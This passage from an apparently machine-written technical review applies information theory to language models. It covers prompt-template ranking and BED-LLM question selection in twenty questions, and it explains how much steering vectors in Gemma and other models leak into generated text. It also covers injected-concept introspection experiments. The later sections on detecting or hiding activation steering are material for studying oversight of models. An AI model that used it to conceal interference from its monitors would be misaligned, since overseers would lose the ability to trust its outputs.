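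The experiments covered eight datasets, including reading comprehension, missing words and film reviews, with 20 handwritten templates and 500 inputs for each. The eight models ranged from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On the largest model, the template chosen by the criterion beat the mean and median accuracy on every dataset and was the best of the 20 on three. On average, its accuracy was 90 per cent of the way from the mean to the best. Two unlabelled inputs were enough to pick a template well above average. With so few examples, the criterion also did better on average than choosing by accuracy on the same number of labelled inputs.

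The ranking was least reliable on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and COPA, which asks which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect. On WiC, guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy and even the best template reached only 54, so there was little improvement to find. On COPA, the largest model reached 78 per cent, but its accuracy would have dropped sharply without the top-ranked template. With the smaller models, high scores went with high accuracy on only about half the datasets. To guard against a single misleading template, Sorensen and colleagues suggest combining the answers from the five highest-scoring ones. This did at least as well as combining all 20 on every dataset but one, with a quarter of the computation.

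### Choosing the next question

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with at most 20 yes-or-no questions. The hidden state is now the object. The expected information gain of a question is the mutual information between the object and the answer, given the answers so far. It is an average over possible answers, so the questioner can compute it before asking. BED-LLM, the method of Choudhury and colleagues, has a language model propose 15 questions at each turn, estimates the gain of each and asks the best one. For a question x and N candidate objects s₁, …, s_N, the estimate is

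gain(x) ≈ H( (1/N) Σ p(y|sₙ, x) ) − (1/N) Σ H( p(y|sₙ, x) )

This is the formula for ranking templates, with candidate objects in place of inputs.

The game has no fixed list of objects, so the model has to supply the candidates. Choudhury and colleagues found that simply sampling candidates from the model works badly. When they asked 200 times for a famous person who fitted the answers so far, most of the replies were the same few names, above all Vincent van Gogh. The model also proposed people who contradicted earlier answers. For example, GPT-4o-mini suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after being told that the person was male. BED-LLM instead asks for a varied list in a single request and aims for at least 15 names. It removes any candidate for which the model gives less than 0.2 probability to an answer already received, and treats the remaining candidates as equally likely.

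Next, the program gives the model each candidate in turn as the hidden object and reads the probabilities of the possible answers from the logits, the raw scores behind the token probabilities. Averaging these probabilities over the candidates gives the predicted distribution of answers, whose entropy is the first term. The second term is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the questioner already knew the object. The estimator is Rao-Blackwellized because it sums over all the answers instead of sampling one.

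Suppose four animals remain. The table gives invented probabilities of a "yes" to three questions.

| | Does it live in water? | Is it a bird? | Would it make a good logo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea otter | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Penguin | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Eagle | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Tortoise | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Entropy of the average (bits) | 0.971 | 1 | 0.971 |
| Mean of the four entropies (bits) | 0.602 | 0 | 0.971 |
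| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.369 | 1 | 0 |

For the water question, the four separate entropies are 0.469, 1, 0.469 and 0.469 bits, which average 0.602. Subtracting this from 0.971 leaves 0.369 bits. The answer to the logo question is just as hard to predict, but knowing the animal does not make it any easier, so the answer reveals nothing. The bird question is the best of the three because it divides the animals evenly and has a definite answer for each one.

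The gain is calculated as if the questioner will update by Bayes' rule, but BED-LLM uses a filter, which is cruder. If the answer to the water question is "no", Bayes' rule leaves the otter with a probability of 4 per cent. The filter removes the otter because the model gave "no" a probability of only 0.1 for that animal. If the other player was thinking of an otter and answered oddly, the filter will keep rejecting the right animal for the rest of the game.

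### Success rates

Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things, without showing the questioner the lists. A language model that knew the object gave the answers. The table shows the percentage of games in which GPT-4o identified the object. The standard errors are between about 3 and 5 percentage points.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
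|---|---|---|---|
| Simply asking the model for a question | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| The same, with written reasoning first | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Question that splits the candidates most evenly | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| BED-LLM without the subtracted term | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| BED-LLM without filtering | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| BED-LLM's questions, but the model picks one | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |

Across all six models and three lists, BED-LLM succeeded about 40 percentage points more often than simply asking the model for a question. The subtracted term helped in all 18 combinations of model and list. It uses the same answer probabilities as the first term, so no others need to be computed. Filtering mattered even more for GPT-4o. Without it, BED-LLM did worse on animals and things than simply asking for a question.

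The three expressions for mutual information are equal only if all their probabilities come from a single joint distribution, which a language model doesn't guarantee. It can predict the answer given the object, or name an object given the answer, and the two sets of predictions need not agree with Bayes' rule. Choudhury and colleagues therefore also tried a version that asks the model for objects consistent with each possible answer and measures the entropy over objects. With GPT-4o, this version identified 70 per cent of the animals, compared with 93 per cent for BED-LLM. It was also far slower. With Qwen2.5-72B, it took 41 hours to play the whole animal set, compared with two and a half for BED-LLM. The researchers' explanation is that a model's uncertainty over "yes" and "no" is more meaningful than its uncertainty over every name it might write.

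The method also helped in a less clear-cut task. The hidden state was a paragraph describing someone's taste in films, and the questioner asked five multiple-choice questions and then recommended ten films. BED-LLM's recommendations earned higher ratings than those from plain prompting, but dropping the subtracted term removed the advantage. Without that term, a question about ice cream can score well because its answer is unpredictable, even though the answer reveals nothing about the person's taste in films.

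### Training a model to ask

BED-LLM repeats the whole calculation of expected information gain at every turn. Two papers from 2026 instead use this quantity as a reward during training, so that the finished model asks good questions without calculating it.

Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, trained two Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They rewarded the models for information gain, estimated as in BED-LLM from the trained model's own probabilities, and for naming the object quickly. The smaller model more than doubled its success rate on animals and plants it had not seen in training. The larger one gained only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Games ran 25 to 36 times faster than with BED-LLM. Hartmann and colleagues leave separating the effects of the two rewards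 to future work, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from rewarding information gain.

Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, objected to letting a model score its own questions, because each training update would then change the scoring as well as the questions. They fixed a list of 200 animals and had GPT-5 supply the probability of each answer for each animal. They used a reward computed from these probabilities to train a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, to reason in writing before asking a question. The trained model outperformed BED-LLM and the method of Hartmann and colleagues on most of the categories tested, and a game took 39 seconds, compared with 2,376 seconds for BED-LLM.

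The list of candidates used in training strongly affected performance. A model trained with 100 varied animals solved 41.3 per cent of its animal games and gained 0.48 bits (0.330 nats) per question. Training with 100 mammals instead lowered these figures to 16.7 per cent and 0.35 bits (0.245 nats). "Is it a mammal?" gives no information when every candidate is a mammal, so training on that list never rewarded one of the best opening questions. The model trained on mammals did worse even when the hidden animal was a mammal.

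Kriz and colleagues also compared the expected gain with the log-ratio for the object and answer that actually occurred in a game. The two have the same average if the hidden objects come from the distribution used to compute p(y). If they don't, the average log-ratio equals the information gain for the objects actually used, plus the KL divergence between the answer distribution predicted for those objects and p(y). Suppose all the hidden animals are mammals, but only half the animals on the list are. The question "Is it a mammal?" then always gets a "yes" and reveals nothing, but its log-ratio is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. Training on the expected gain gave a success rate of 43.3 per cent on animals, against 34.0 per cent for the log-ratio. On celebrities, the log-ratio did better, with 23.3 per cent against 17.3.

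A question can also be worth asking even if its immediate information gain is zero. In a test environment with 32 diseases, only eight of the 24 disease tests were informative in each game, and one additional test revealed which eight. That test provides no information about the disease itself, so rewarding immediate gain does not encourage a model to choose it. A model rewarded for the gain over two steps learned to run it first. After five tests, an exact Bayesian calculation could identify the disease 75 per cent of the time from that model's results, compared with 30 per cent for the model trained on immediate gain. Each figure comes from a single training run. In ordinary games of twenty questions, looking ahead raised the gain by less than 0.02 bits per question.

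Both groups also tested their models on MediQ, a simulated medical consultation in which the model questions a patient. Hartmann and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.7 to 47.6 per cent after training on ordinary twenty questions, while their larger model hardly changed. Kriz and colleagues trained on guessing games about diseases and had GPT-5 make the final diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 90.5 to 94.7 per cent on 95 skin cases and from 84.8 to 90.2 per cent on 92 cases from specialties not covered in training. These gains are promising but uncertain, because with so few cases each figure has a standard error of 2 to 4 points.

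### A model as source and a model as stand-in

In twenty questions, another player gives the answers. The questioner's model only predicts what that player would say about an otter or a penguin, so its probabilities stand in for the player's. In Sorensen and colleagues' work, the model's probabilities stand in for how likely each answer about a review is to be correct, because a confident answer is useful only if it tends to be correct. If the probabilities are a poor approximation in either case, the formula gives the mutual information for the model's predictions rather than for the real answers.

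In the animal example, the model was undecided about whether a penguin lives in water. If the real player always says "yes" for the otter and the penguin and "no" for the other two, the water question gives 1 bit of information, not the calculated 0.369. The calculation can also overestimate the gain. The bird question has a calculated gain of 1 bit, but it gives no information if the player answers at random.

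With the Lisbon chatbot, scoring every prompt by the same wrong rule could only underestimate the leak, apart from sampling error, because the scores were averaged over answers the chatbot had really given. The expected information gain instead weights possible answers by the model's own predictions. A mistaken model then determines both the scores and their weights, so the estimate can be too high. Averaging over real answers restores the lower bound, provided the hidden objects come from the assumed prior. For the player who is certain about penguins, the model's log-ratios average 0.67 bits over the four animals, below the true 1 bit.

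A stand-in model can still be good enough for choosing questions. BED-LLM kept its advantage when a different language model gave the answers. It only needs to rank the questions correctly. In one game that Choudhury and colleagues examined, estimates from 10 candidates gave five questions the same ranking as estimates from 85, although the values had not yet settled. Winning more games is therefore weak evidence that the estimates in bits are accurate. Some results also suggest that weaker models make poor stand-ins. In Hartmann and colleagues' reimplementation, BED-LLM did worse than the untrained 14-billion-parameter model on animals. Kriz and colleagues found only modest gains from BED-LLM on their small model, and suggest that the model may represent the candidates and their answers too poorly.

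None of this applies when the model wrote the text itself. Its token probabilities are then the true probabilities of its replies, because the sampling program draws the replies from them. This holds for a travel chatbot even if it is wrong about every hotel in Lisbon. The estimate still depends on the candidate list, the prior and the sampling settings, but not on how well the model predicts another player.

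Whether a model is a source or a stand-in depends on the question. If the model in the film-review example samples only from the two permitted answers, 0.531 bits is exactly how much its answer reveals about which kind of review it received. Swapping the labels doesn't change this amount, nor should it. Using the same number to predict the model's accuracy is a guess.

The probabilities must also be the ones the model samples from, not ones it reports. In Kriz and colleagues' training, GPT-5 wrote its probabilities as numbers in a reply. Even if GPT-5 were the player answering the questions, it might not say "yes" with the probabilities it reported.

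## Eight steering directions in Gemma 2: tracking the hidden state token by token

So far the hidden state has stayed the same while the model wrote. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) let it change at random from one token to the next. The model is again the source of the text, so its probabilities are the true ones, but a document of 256 tokens has far too many possible sequences of hidden states to score one by one. A recursion that goes token by token can still give the exact answer, as long as each token depends only on the text before it and the current hidden state. Steered text doesn't normally meet that condition, so Jerpelea had to change how the model stores earlier tokens.

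The experiment tested whether a model trained on text learns to track a hidden variable that influenced the text. Earlier demonstrations had mostly used artificial token sequences. Jerpelea wanted English prose in which the experimenter knew the hidden variable's value at every token.

### A hidden state that moves around a ring

The writer is Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weights model. The steering vectors come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set. Many of these directions correspond to a recognisable topic or pattern. This autoencoder has about 16,000 directions for the activations at layer 12, and Jerpelea selected eight. They are nearly at right angles to one another, do not tend to be active together in natural text, and change the model's predictions when added. Their meanings did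 not matter, and Jerpelea preferred directions whose influence would be hard to see in the text.

To steer along direction i, the program adds this vector to the activations at each layer ℓ from 12 to 23:

strength × aᵢ × (ρ_ℓ / ρ₁₂) × dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction, with length 1, and aᵢ is its average size when it is active. The ratio ρ_ℓ/ρ₁₂ compares the average length of the activations at layer ℓ with that at layer 12. Activations grow from layer to layer, so without this factor the vector would have less effect at later layers. Jerpelea steered at many layers because later layers could undo steering at a single one. Jerpelea chose a strength of 1.5 after trying several values, looking for a strong effect that did not spoil the text.

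Exactly one direction is active at each token. The eight directions form a ring, and before each new token the active direction stays the same with probability 0.95 or switches to one of its two neighbours, with probability 0.025 for each. A direction lasts 20 tokens on average. The first 12 tokens of each document come from a prepared set of openings and Gemma generates the other 244, so the direction changes about 12 times per document. The prose is passable but odd. In one sample, a game is to keep "a relaxing feeling with a definite imperative aim".

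### An observer who knows everything but the state

Jerpelea compares other readers with an ideal observer, who knows the transition probabilities and can compute Gemma's token probabilities under each of the eight directions. The observer does not know which direction is active, and updates a posterior over the eight after every token.

Let sₜ be the direction active at token t, yₜ the token, and bₜ(j) the observer's probability for direction j after reading it. Tᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from direction i to direction j. The update is

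bₜ(j) = (1/cₜ) × p(yₜ | sₜ = j, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) × Σᵢ bₜ₋₁(i) Tᵢⱼ

The sum on the right accounts for the possibility that the steering direction may have changed since the previous token. Multiplying by the token probability then gives more weight to the directions under which the token was likely, and dividing by cₜ makes the eight results add up to 1. This calculation is called the forward recursion, and it is used for hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and influences what an observer sees.

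Suppose there are only two directions, A and B, which are equally likely at the start, and the state switches between them with probability 0.05 after each token. If the first token has probability 0.3 under A and 0.1 under B, multiplying by the prior gives 0.15 and 0.05. These add up to 0.20, so the observer now gives A a probability of 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. The possible switch before the next token lowers this to 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725. If the second token has probability 0.2 under A and 0.4 under B, the products are 0.145 and 0.110. These add up to 0.255, so the probability of A falls to 0.145 / 0.255 = 0.569.

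The two sums, 0.20 and 0.255, are c₁ and c₂. As Pfister (2010), in *The Capacity of Finite-State Channels in the High-Noise Regime*, points out, each normalising constant is the probability of the next symbol given the earlier ones. By the chain rule, their product is the marginal likelihood of the whole text:

log₂ p(y) = Σₜ log₂ cₜ

In the example, p(y) is 0.20 × 0.255 = 0.051. The four possible paths (AA, AB, BA and BB) contribute 0.0285, 0.003, 0.0005 and 0.019, which also add up to 0.051.

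Gemma's documents have too many possible paths to list. The ring allows three moves at each step, so a 244-token document has 8 × 3²⁴³ paths, a number with 117 digits. The recursion needs only eight token probabilities at each position, or 1,952 for the document. At each position it can merge all the paths that end in the same direction because, given the text, what follows depends only on that direction.

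### From the constants to bits

The hidden state S is now the whole path s₁, s₂, … through the ring. Once the path is known, the probability of the text is the product of the token probabilities under the directions that were active. The mutual information between path and text is therefore

I(S;Y) = mean of Σₜ log₂ [ p(yₜ | sₜ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / cₜ ]

This is the log-ratio used for the Lisbon chatbot, split into one term per token. If the true path in the two-direction example was AA, the terms are log₂(0.3/0.20) = 0.58 bits and log₂(0.2/0.255) = −0.35 bits, which add up to a log-ratio of 0.23 bits for the text. The experimenter knows the true path of every document, so they can estimate the leak by running the recursion forward once per document and averaging the log-ratios.

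Communications engineers use the same method to measure how much information a noisy channel transmits. In *Simulation-Based Computation of Information Rates for Channels with Memory*, Arnold, Loeliger and colleagues sample one long input sequence and the matching output, then run the forward recursion over them. In *Bounds on the Information Rate of Markov Channels with Free-Running Continuous State*, Barletta, Magarini and colleagues give a formula for the information per observation that contains the same ratio. In their model each observation depends only on the current hidden state, but Gemma's tokens also depend on the earlier text, so both probabilities above are conditional on that text.

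Summing over the vocabulary at each position reduces the noise here too, as long as the experimenter weights the eight next-token distributions by the observer's probabilities after the possible move.

### What the reported accuracies imply

Jerpelea reports that the ideal observer names the current direction correctly 76.2 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for a blind guess, but does not report the mutual information. The paper also says that the hidden variable adds roughly 0.05 to 0.1 nats (0.07 to 0.14 bits) of evidence per token, but does not explain where this figure comes from.

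The transition probabilities set an upper limit. If the observer knew the current direction for certain, the uncertainty about the next one would be

0.95 log₂(1/0.95) + 2 × 0.025 log₂(1/0.025) = 0.336 bits

This is the entropy rate of the chain, so in the long run a text cannot reveal more than 0.336 bits per token about the path. If all eight directions are equally likely at the start, the path over 244 tokens has an entropy of 3 + 243 × 0.336, or about 85 bits. Most of this is uncertainty about the exact tokens at which the direction changes.

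The observer's accuracy sets a lower limit on the information per token. Each possible move makes the observer less certain, and each token, on average, makes the observer more certain. These effects must balance over a long text because the uncertainty about eight directions can't keep growing. We can therefore find the information per token by calculating how much uncertainty a possible move adds. It adds 0.336 bits for an observer who is certain of the direction and nothing for one who considers all eight equally likely. If the observer gives one direction a probability of 0.762 and divides the rest evenly among the other seven, a possible move raises the entropy by 0.15 bits, from 1.46 to 1.61.

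The increase is smaller if most of the remaining probability is on the two neighbours, where a move would lead anyway, but it is always at least about 0.105 bits. If the observer's confidence varies from token to token but averages 0.762, the average increase can't be below this minimum, because the increase is a convex function of the probabilities. An accuracy of 76.2 per cent therefore requires at least 0.105 bits (0.073 nats) of information per token, assuming the observer's posteriors are exact.

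| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observer's accuracy | 76.2% | reported by Jerpelea |
| Accuracy of a probe on the student model | 57.7% | reported by Jerpelea |
| Evidence per token | 0.07–0.14 bits | reported by Jerpelea, method not given |
| Entropy rate of the chain | 0.336 bits per token | calculated from the transition probabilities |
| Entropy of a 244-token path | about 85 bits | calculated, with equally likely starting directions |
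| Information rate | between 0.105 and 0.336 bits per token | calculated from the accuracy and the transition probabilities |

The upper part of Jerpelea's range fits these limits, but 0.07 bits is too low to be the information rate. It may be a different quantity, such as the evidence for a reader who has forgotten the earlier text, which is what you would measure by giving all eight directions equal weight at every token. Running the formula over the documents would settle this, and the observer's calculation already produces all the inputs.

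At 0.105 bits per token, a document reveals at least 25 bits about its path. If one of the eight directions were fixed for the whole document, the text could reveal at most 3 bits about it, however long the text was. But 25 bits is less than a third of the path's entropy, so much of the path remains unknown even to an ideal reader.

The 57.7 per cent comes from a student model without access to Gemma. Jerpelea trained the student, a transformer with 110 million parameters, from scratch on 400,000 of the documents. He then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the observer's posteriors from the student's internal activations, on 4,000 new documents and tested it on 1,000 more. By Fano's inequality, the probe's guess carries at least 0.83 bits of information about the current direction, and the observer's guess carries at least 1.54 bits.

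The student had seen only text, but fitting the probe required the observer's posteriors. An outsider with only the documents could not have built it, so the 57.7 per cent shows what the student's activations contain, not what such an outsider could guess. A second student, trained on documents in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached about 52 per cent on the ring documents. The two students did equally well before the first change of direction in each document, where knowing the ring doesn't help. Jerpelea concludes that the first student had learned which directions follow which, as well as how each one affects the text.

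### Why the cache has to be rebuilt

The recursion depends on an assumption that ordinary text generation violates. A transformer uses attention to take information from earlier tokens when it processes a new one. To avoid reprocessing the whole text each time, it stores two sets of vectors, called keys and values, for every earlier token at every layer. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes how a change to the activations at one token spreads up through the later layers and forward into later tokens.

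If Gemma kept its cache in the usual way, the stored vectors for token 40 would depend on the direction active at that token. The model could use those vectors when computing the probability of token 200, so that probability would depend on the directions at all earlier tokens as well as on the text and the current direction. Two paths with the same text and current direction would then give different probabilities for what follows, so the recursion could no longer merge them and the calculation would have to follow every path separately. The number of paths grows eightfold with each token if any direction can follow any other, and threefold on the ring.

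Jerpelea therefore rebuilds the cache at every token, so the stored context never contains any steering. The program steers the model as the model chooses each token, then keeps the token and discards the steered activations. Only the text and the current direction carry over from one step to the next, as the recursion requires.

The scoring program must likewise compute the context without steering and add each of the eight vectors only at the position whose next token is being scored. Running the model once over a finished document with the vector added at every position would give wrong scores, even with the right vector, layers and strength. Later positions would attend to steered versions of the earlier ones, which didn't happen when Gemma wrote the document.

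This also limits how far the result applies to ordinary steering, which usually leaves the cache alone. The cache's effect seems to depend on how often one steers. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, by adding a vector only at paragraph breaks. To isolate the effect of the cache, Vitenko scored 789 of the steered answers (1.93 million tokens) with and without the vector. For tokens immediately after a steered break, the median ratio between the two probabilities was 793. For all other tokens, which the vector could affect only through the cache, the median was 1.00, and 99.1 per cent of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2.

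That is negligible for Vitenko's purpose, which was to check that steering did not gradually damage the model, but it may matter when measuring a leak. A ratio of 0.8 is a difference of 0.32 bits at one token, about three times the minimum information rate in Jerpelea's documents. Ignoring the cache would be safe only if such errors nearly cancelled over the text.

Steering at more positions probably makes things worse. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports results from 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B in which the cache was kept throughout.

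For one standard method, the share of replies that were both fluent and on topic fell from 36 to 10 per cent. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) attributes this decline to repetition loops. Its model and measure differ from Vitenko's, so the contrast is only suggestive.

An experimenter who keeps the cache can at least test the approximation on short texts. Over five tokens, the hidden state can take only 648 paths on the ring, so the experimenter can score each path with its own cache and compare the exact sum with the recursion's result.

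### One vector for the whole text

This problem does not arise if the same vector stays active throughout. Eight candidate vectors give only eight possible histories, so each candidate can have its own cache. The calculation is the same as for eight secret prompts, except that each candidate's vector is added at the same layers and positions as during generation. A single parallel run per candidate is correct in this case because the earlier positions were steered when the model wrote the later ones.

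Reproducing the same steering positions can take some care. Some experimenters steer only the answer, and others also steer the user's question. Vitenko's main method starts at the 256th generated token, steers only at paragraph breaks inside the model's reasoning, and scales the vector to the length of the current activation. A scoring program can follow all these rules because it has the tokens and recomputes the activations, but it has to apply them identically for every candidate.

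Vitenko's median ratio of 793 corresponds to 9.6 bits at a single token, so leaving out the vector at one steered position can change a text's score by more than the 3 bits needed to identify one of eight directions. Leaving the vector out of every run is harder to notice. It makes the eight scores identical, so the estimated leak is exactly zero.

If the reader doesn't know the strength either, the list can include each vector at several strengths. A continuous family of vectors needs other methods.

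### Strength, leaks and damage

A stronger vector usually leaks more information, but not in proportion to its strength. Suppose a model is about to write one of eight equally likely words, and each of eight steering vectors adds its strength α to the raw score of a different word. This multiplies the odds of that word by e^α. If the eight vectors are equally likely, one word reveals the following about which vector is in use.

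| Strength α | Probability of the favoured word | Leak (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.155 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.191 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.514 | 0.635 |
| 4 | 0.886 | 2.170 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 2.970 |

When the steering strength is small, doubling it multiplies the leak by a little more than four. At high strengths the leak levels off just below 3 bits, the most that the output can reveal about which of the eight directions was used.

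*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves a related result for a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. Steering raises the model's cross-entropy, which is the average negative log probability it assigns to each token, and for small strengths the increase is proportional to the square of the strength. Here the increase equals the KL divergence between the unsteered and steered predictions, so it is also the average evidence against steering from a token of unsteered text. When the strength is small, a reader who initially thinks steered and unsteered text equally likely would gain, on average, about a quarter as much information from a token about whether the text was steered. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that cross-entropy followed the same U-shaped curve around zero strength in eleven real models.

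In real models, steering is obvious at very high strengths. The last step before the output rescales the activations to a standard size, so when the added vector is much larger than everything else, little except the vector remains. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the predictions then stop depending on the prompt, and a few tokens dominate. With a vector for "evil" at a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "horrifying", "destruction" and "murderous". A reader can spot such a text, and tell it from one steered towards "joy", without using probabilities.

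Damage appears well before that point. Researchers often measure it by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), one steering vector gave a perplexity of 7.62 on ordinary encyclopaedia text at the lowest strength tested and 401 at three times that strength, a rise from 2.9 to 8.6 bits per token. Ordinary text is thus nearly 6 bits per token less probable under the strong steering than under the weak, so a handful of tokens is enough to rule out the strong steering. Random vectors left perplexity close to its normal level, so how much a vector shows in the output depends on more than its size. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) reports that even weak steering, at a strength of 1, worsened perplexity on almost all topics.

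A reader with a suspicious text would instead score it with the unsteered model. Garbled text is very improbable under that model, which is strong evidence that something interfered. Repetition loops are easy to see, but they can escape this test because a language model assigns a high probability to the tenth copy of a phrase.

A reader may be able to tell that a model was steered without being able to tell which vector was used. For example, if all eight vectors at high strength produced the same garbled text, the mutual information would be zero when the candidate list contained only the eight steered versions. Adding an unsteered version to the list would raise it above zero, because the garbling would distinguish the steered versions from the unsteered one.

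Steering can also be easy to detect when the text is undamaged. Vitenko's vector makes a reasoning model less likely to interrupt its work with expressions of doubt. On a standard set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, it shortened the output by 45.8 per cent and lowered accuracy by only 0.82 percentage points. In an earlier test with a similar vector, 41.8 per cent of the sixth to tenth paragraphs of normal answers began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Hmm", compared with 0.4 per cent in steered answers. For a reader who starts with even odds, checking whether one of these paragraphs begins with such a phrase gives 0.23 bits about whether Vitenko steered the model.

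## Injected concepts: what a model reports and what its text reveals

Jerpelea's steering vectors changed which words Gemma wrote, so a reader could look for signs of the vectors in the text. An experimenter can also add a vector while a model reads text that is already fixed. The vector then leaves no trace in the transcript, but it changes the keys and values the model stores for those tokens, which can affect what the model writes later. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used this set-up to test whether a model can report that someone has interfered with its activations, and they measured part of the result in bits.

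### Asking a model about an injection

The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers. The researchers made a steering vector for each of nine concepts: cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music. They added one vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed an opening message and a prewritten reply consisting of a pair of brackets. Then they removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. They supplied the words "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word was "yes".

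With no further explanation, this probability was 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. The researchers then added a document to the opening message that explained how a transformer can access its earlier internal states and quoted an earlier study in which Anthropic's models had sometimes noticed injections. The probability rose to 39.9 per cent after an injection and 0.8 per cent without one. If an injection happens half the time, this raises the information one answer gives about whether it happened from roughly 0.0001 bits to 0.21 bits.

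The effect of a document varied between models. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document raised the false positive rate to 97 per cent and lowered accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, to 37.9 per cent. This is worse than guessing, but the answers are still informative. If the model always answers "yes" or "no", these figures mean that it says "no" 3 per cent of the time without an injection and about 27 per cent of the time with one. A reader who knows this can treat "no" as a sign of injection, and each answer gives an average of about 0.09 bits of information about whether there was one.

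Random vectors of the same size raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average in the main model, compared with 21.1 points for concept vectors. Injection hardly affected answers to simple factual questions, but it moved answers about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions, the answers about misconceptions moved more than answers about the injection itself. A "yes" could therefore be partly a side effect of disturbing the model when it is unsure, so it matters whether the model can also name the concept.

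### Where the 1.05 bits come from

For this test, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and "no injection", and asked for the number of the injected concept. They repeated each trial with the list in five orders. They read the probabilities of the digits instead of sampling answers, removed the "no injection" option and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. They then calculated the mutual information between the injected and the named concept in the same way as for the Lisbon chatbot. It was 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the explanatory one, out of a maximum of log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, for nine equally likely concepts. Across all 24 combinations of question wording and document, it ranged from 0.52 to 1.66 bits.

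The researchers computed these probabilities from layer 62 rather than from the model's output. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer's activations to get token probabilities. The mutual information fell sharply in the last two layers, so 1.05 bits overstates how much someone would learn from the digit the model prints.

Removing the "no injection" option can also change the estimate a lot. If the model gave that option a probability of 0.9 whatever the concept, only one answer in ten would name a concept. The average answer would then reveal 0.105 bits, but the estimate with the option removed would be 1.05 bits. Averaging over the five list orders can lower the estimate but not raise it, because a reader who knows the order can correct for any preference the model has for particular digits.

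The model correctly named programming in 99.7 per cent of the trials where it was injected and truth in 95.6 per cent, but cats and bread in less than 1 per cent. It also chose programming or truth in 75 per cent of all trials, whatever the researchers had injected. The entropy of the named concept, calculated from the reported frequencies, is about 2.06 bits, so the answers could not have revealed 3.17 bits even if they had contained no noise.

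Taken literally, the model's answer is right 29.7 per cent of the time, against 11.1 per cent by chance. A reader who knows how the model tends to answer can guess the injected concept more accurately. The model answered "death" for only 5.9 per cent of death injections, but for more than 10 per cent of fear injections, so on seeing "death" this reader should guess fear rather than death. The mutual information includes the gain from reinterpreting answers this way, but the 29.7 per cent accuracy doesn't.

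### Separating the transcript from the answer

A reader of the whole conversation sees both the transcript up to the question, T, and the answer, A. The chain rule of information divides what they learn into two parts:

I(S; T, A) = I(S;T) + I(S;A|T)

The first term is how much the transcript has already revealed about the injected concept. The second is how much the answer adds for someone who has read the transcript, so its prior is that reader's posterior after the transcript. Token probabilities give both terms because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and the transcript's tokens make up the first term and the answer's tokens the second.

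In this experiment the first term is zero because the researchers fixed the wording in advance and the order of the list did not depend on the concept. Everything the answer reveals about the concept must therefore have come through the stored activations.

The result would be hard to interpret if the model had written its opening reply during the injection. Suppose each of the nine vectors made the model write a paragraph that was unmistakably about its concept. The paragraph would reveal all 3.17 bits, so the later answer "cats" would add no information. Measured on its own, the answer would still carry 3.17 bits, but the model could have found it by rereading the paragraph.

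The second term also has to be conditional on the transcript because the digit 7 can identify the concept only when the list is known. Any concept could be in seventh place, so the digit alone reveals nothing about the concept. Adding the information in the transcript alone to the information in the answer alone would give zero here, although the two together are informative.

Mutual information doesn't show how the stored activations produced the answer. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) object that the effects of an injection may persist without the model recognising them as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. A lingering representation of truth could make the model choose "truth" from a list without monitoring its own states, and the mutual information would be the same.

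### An observer with only the transcript

Lederman and Mahowald tested two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. In one control, they showed a model a transcript of an injection experiment and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into the other model in the conversation. The transcript was the same in every trial, so by the data-processing inequality no outside reader could learn anything from it. But Lederman and Mahowald were steering the observing model while it answered, so it was not an ordinary outside reader.

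At many layers, the steered observer reported an injection in the other model about as often as in itself. Its answers about the other model contain information about its own steering. They suggest that steering at those layers makes the model more likely to agree with claims of this kind, so a "yes" about itself is weak evidence of introspection.

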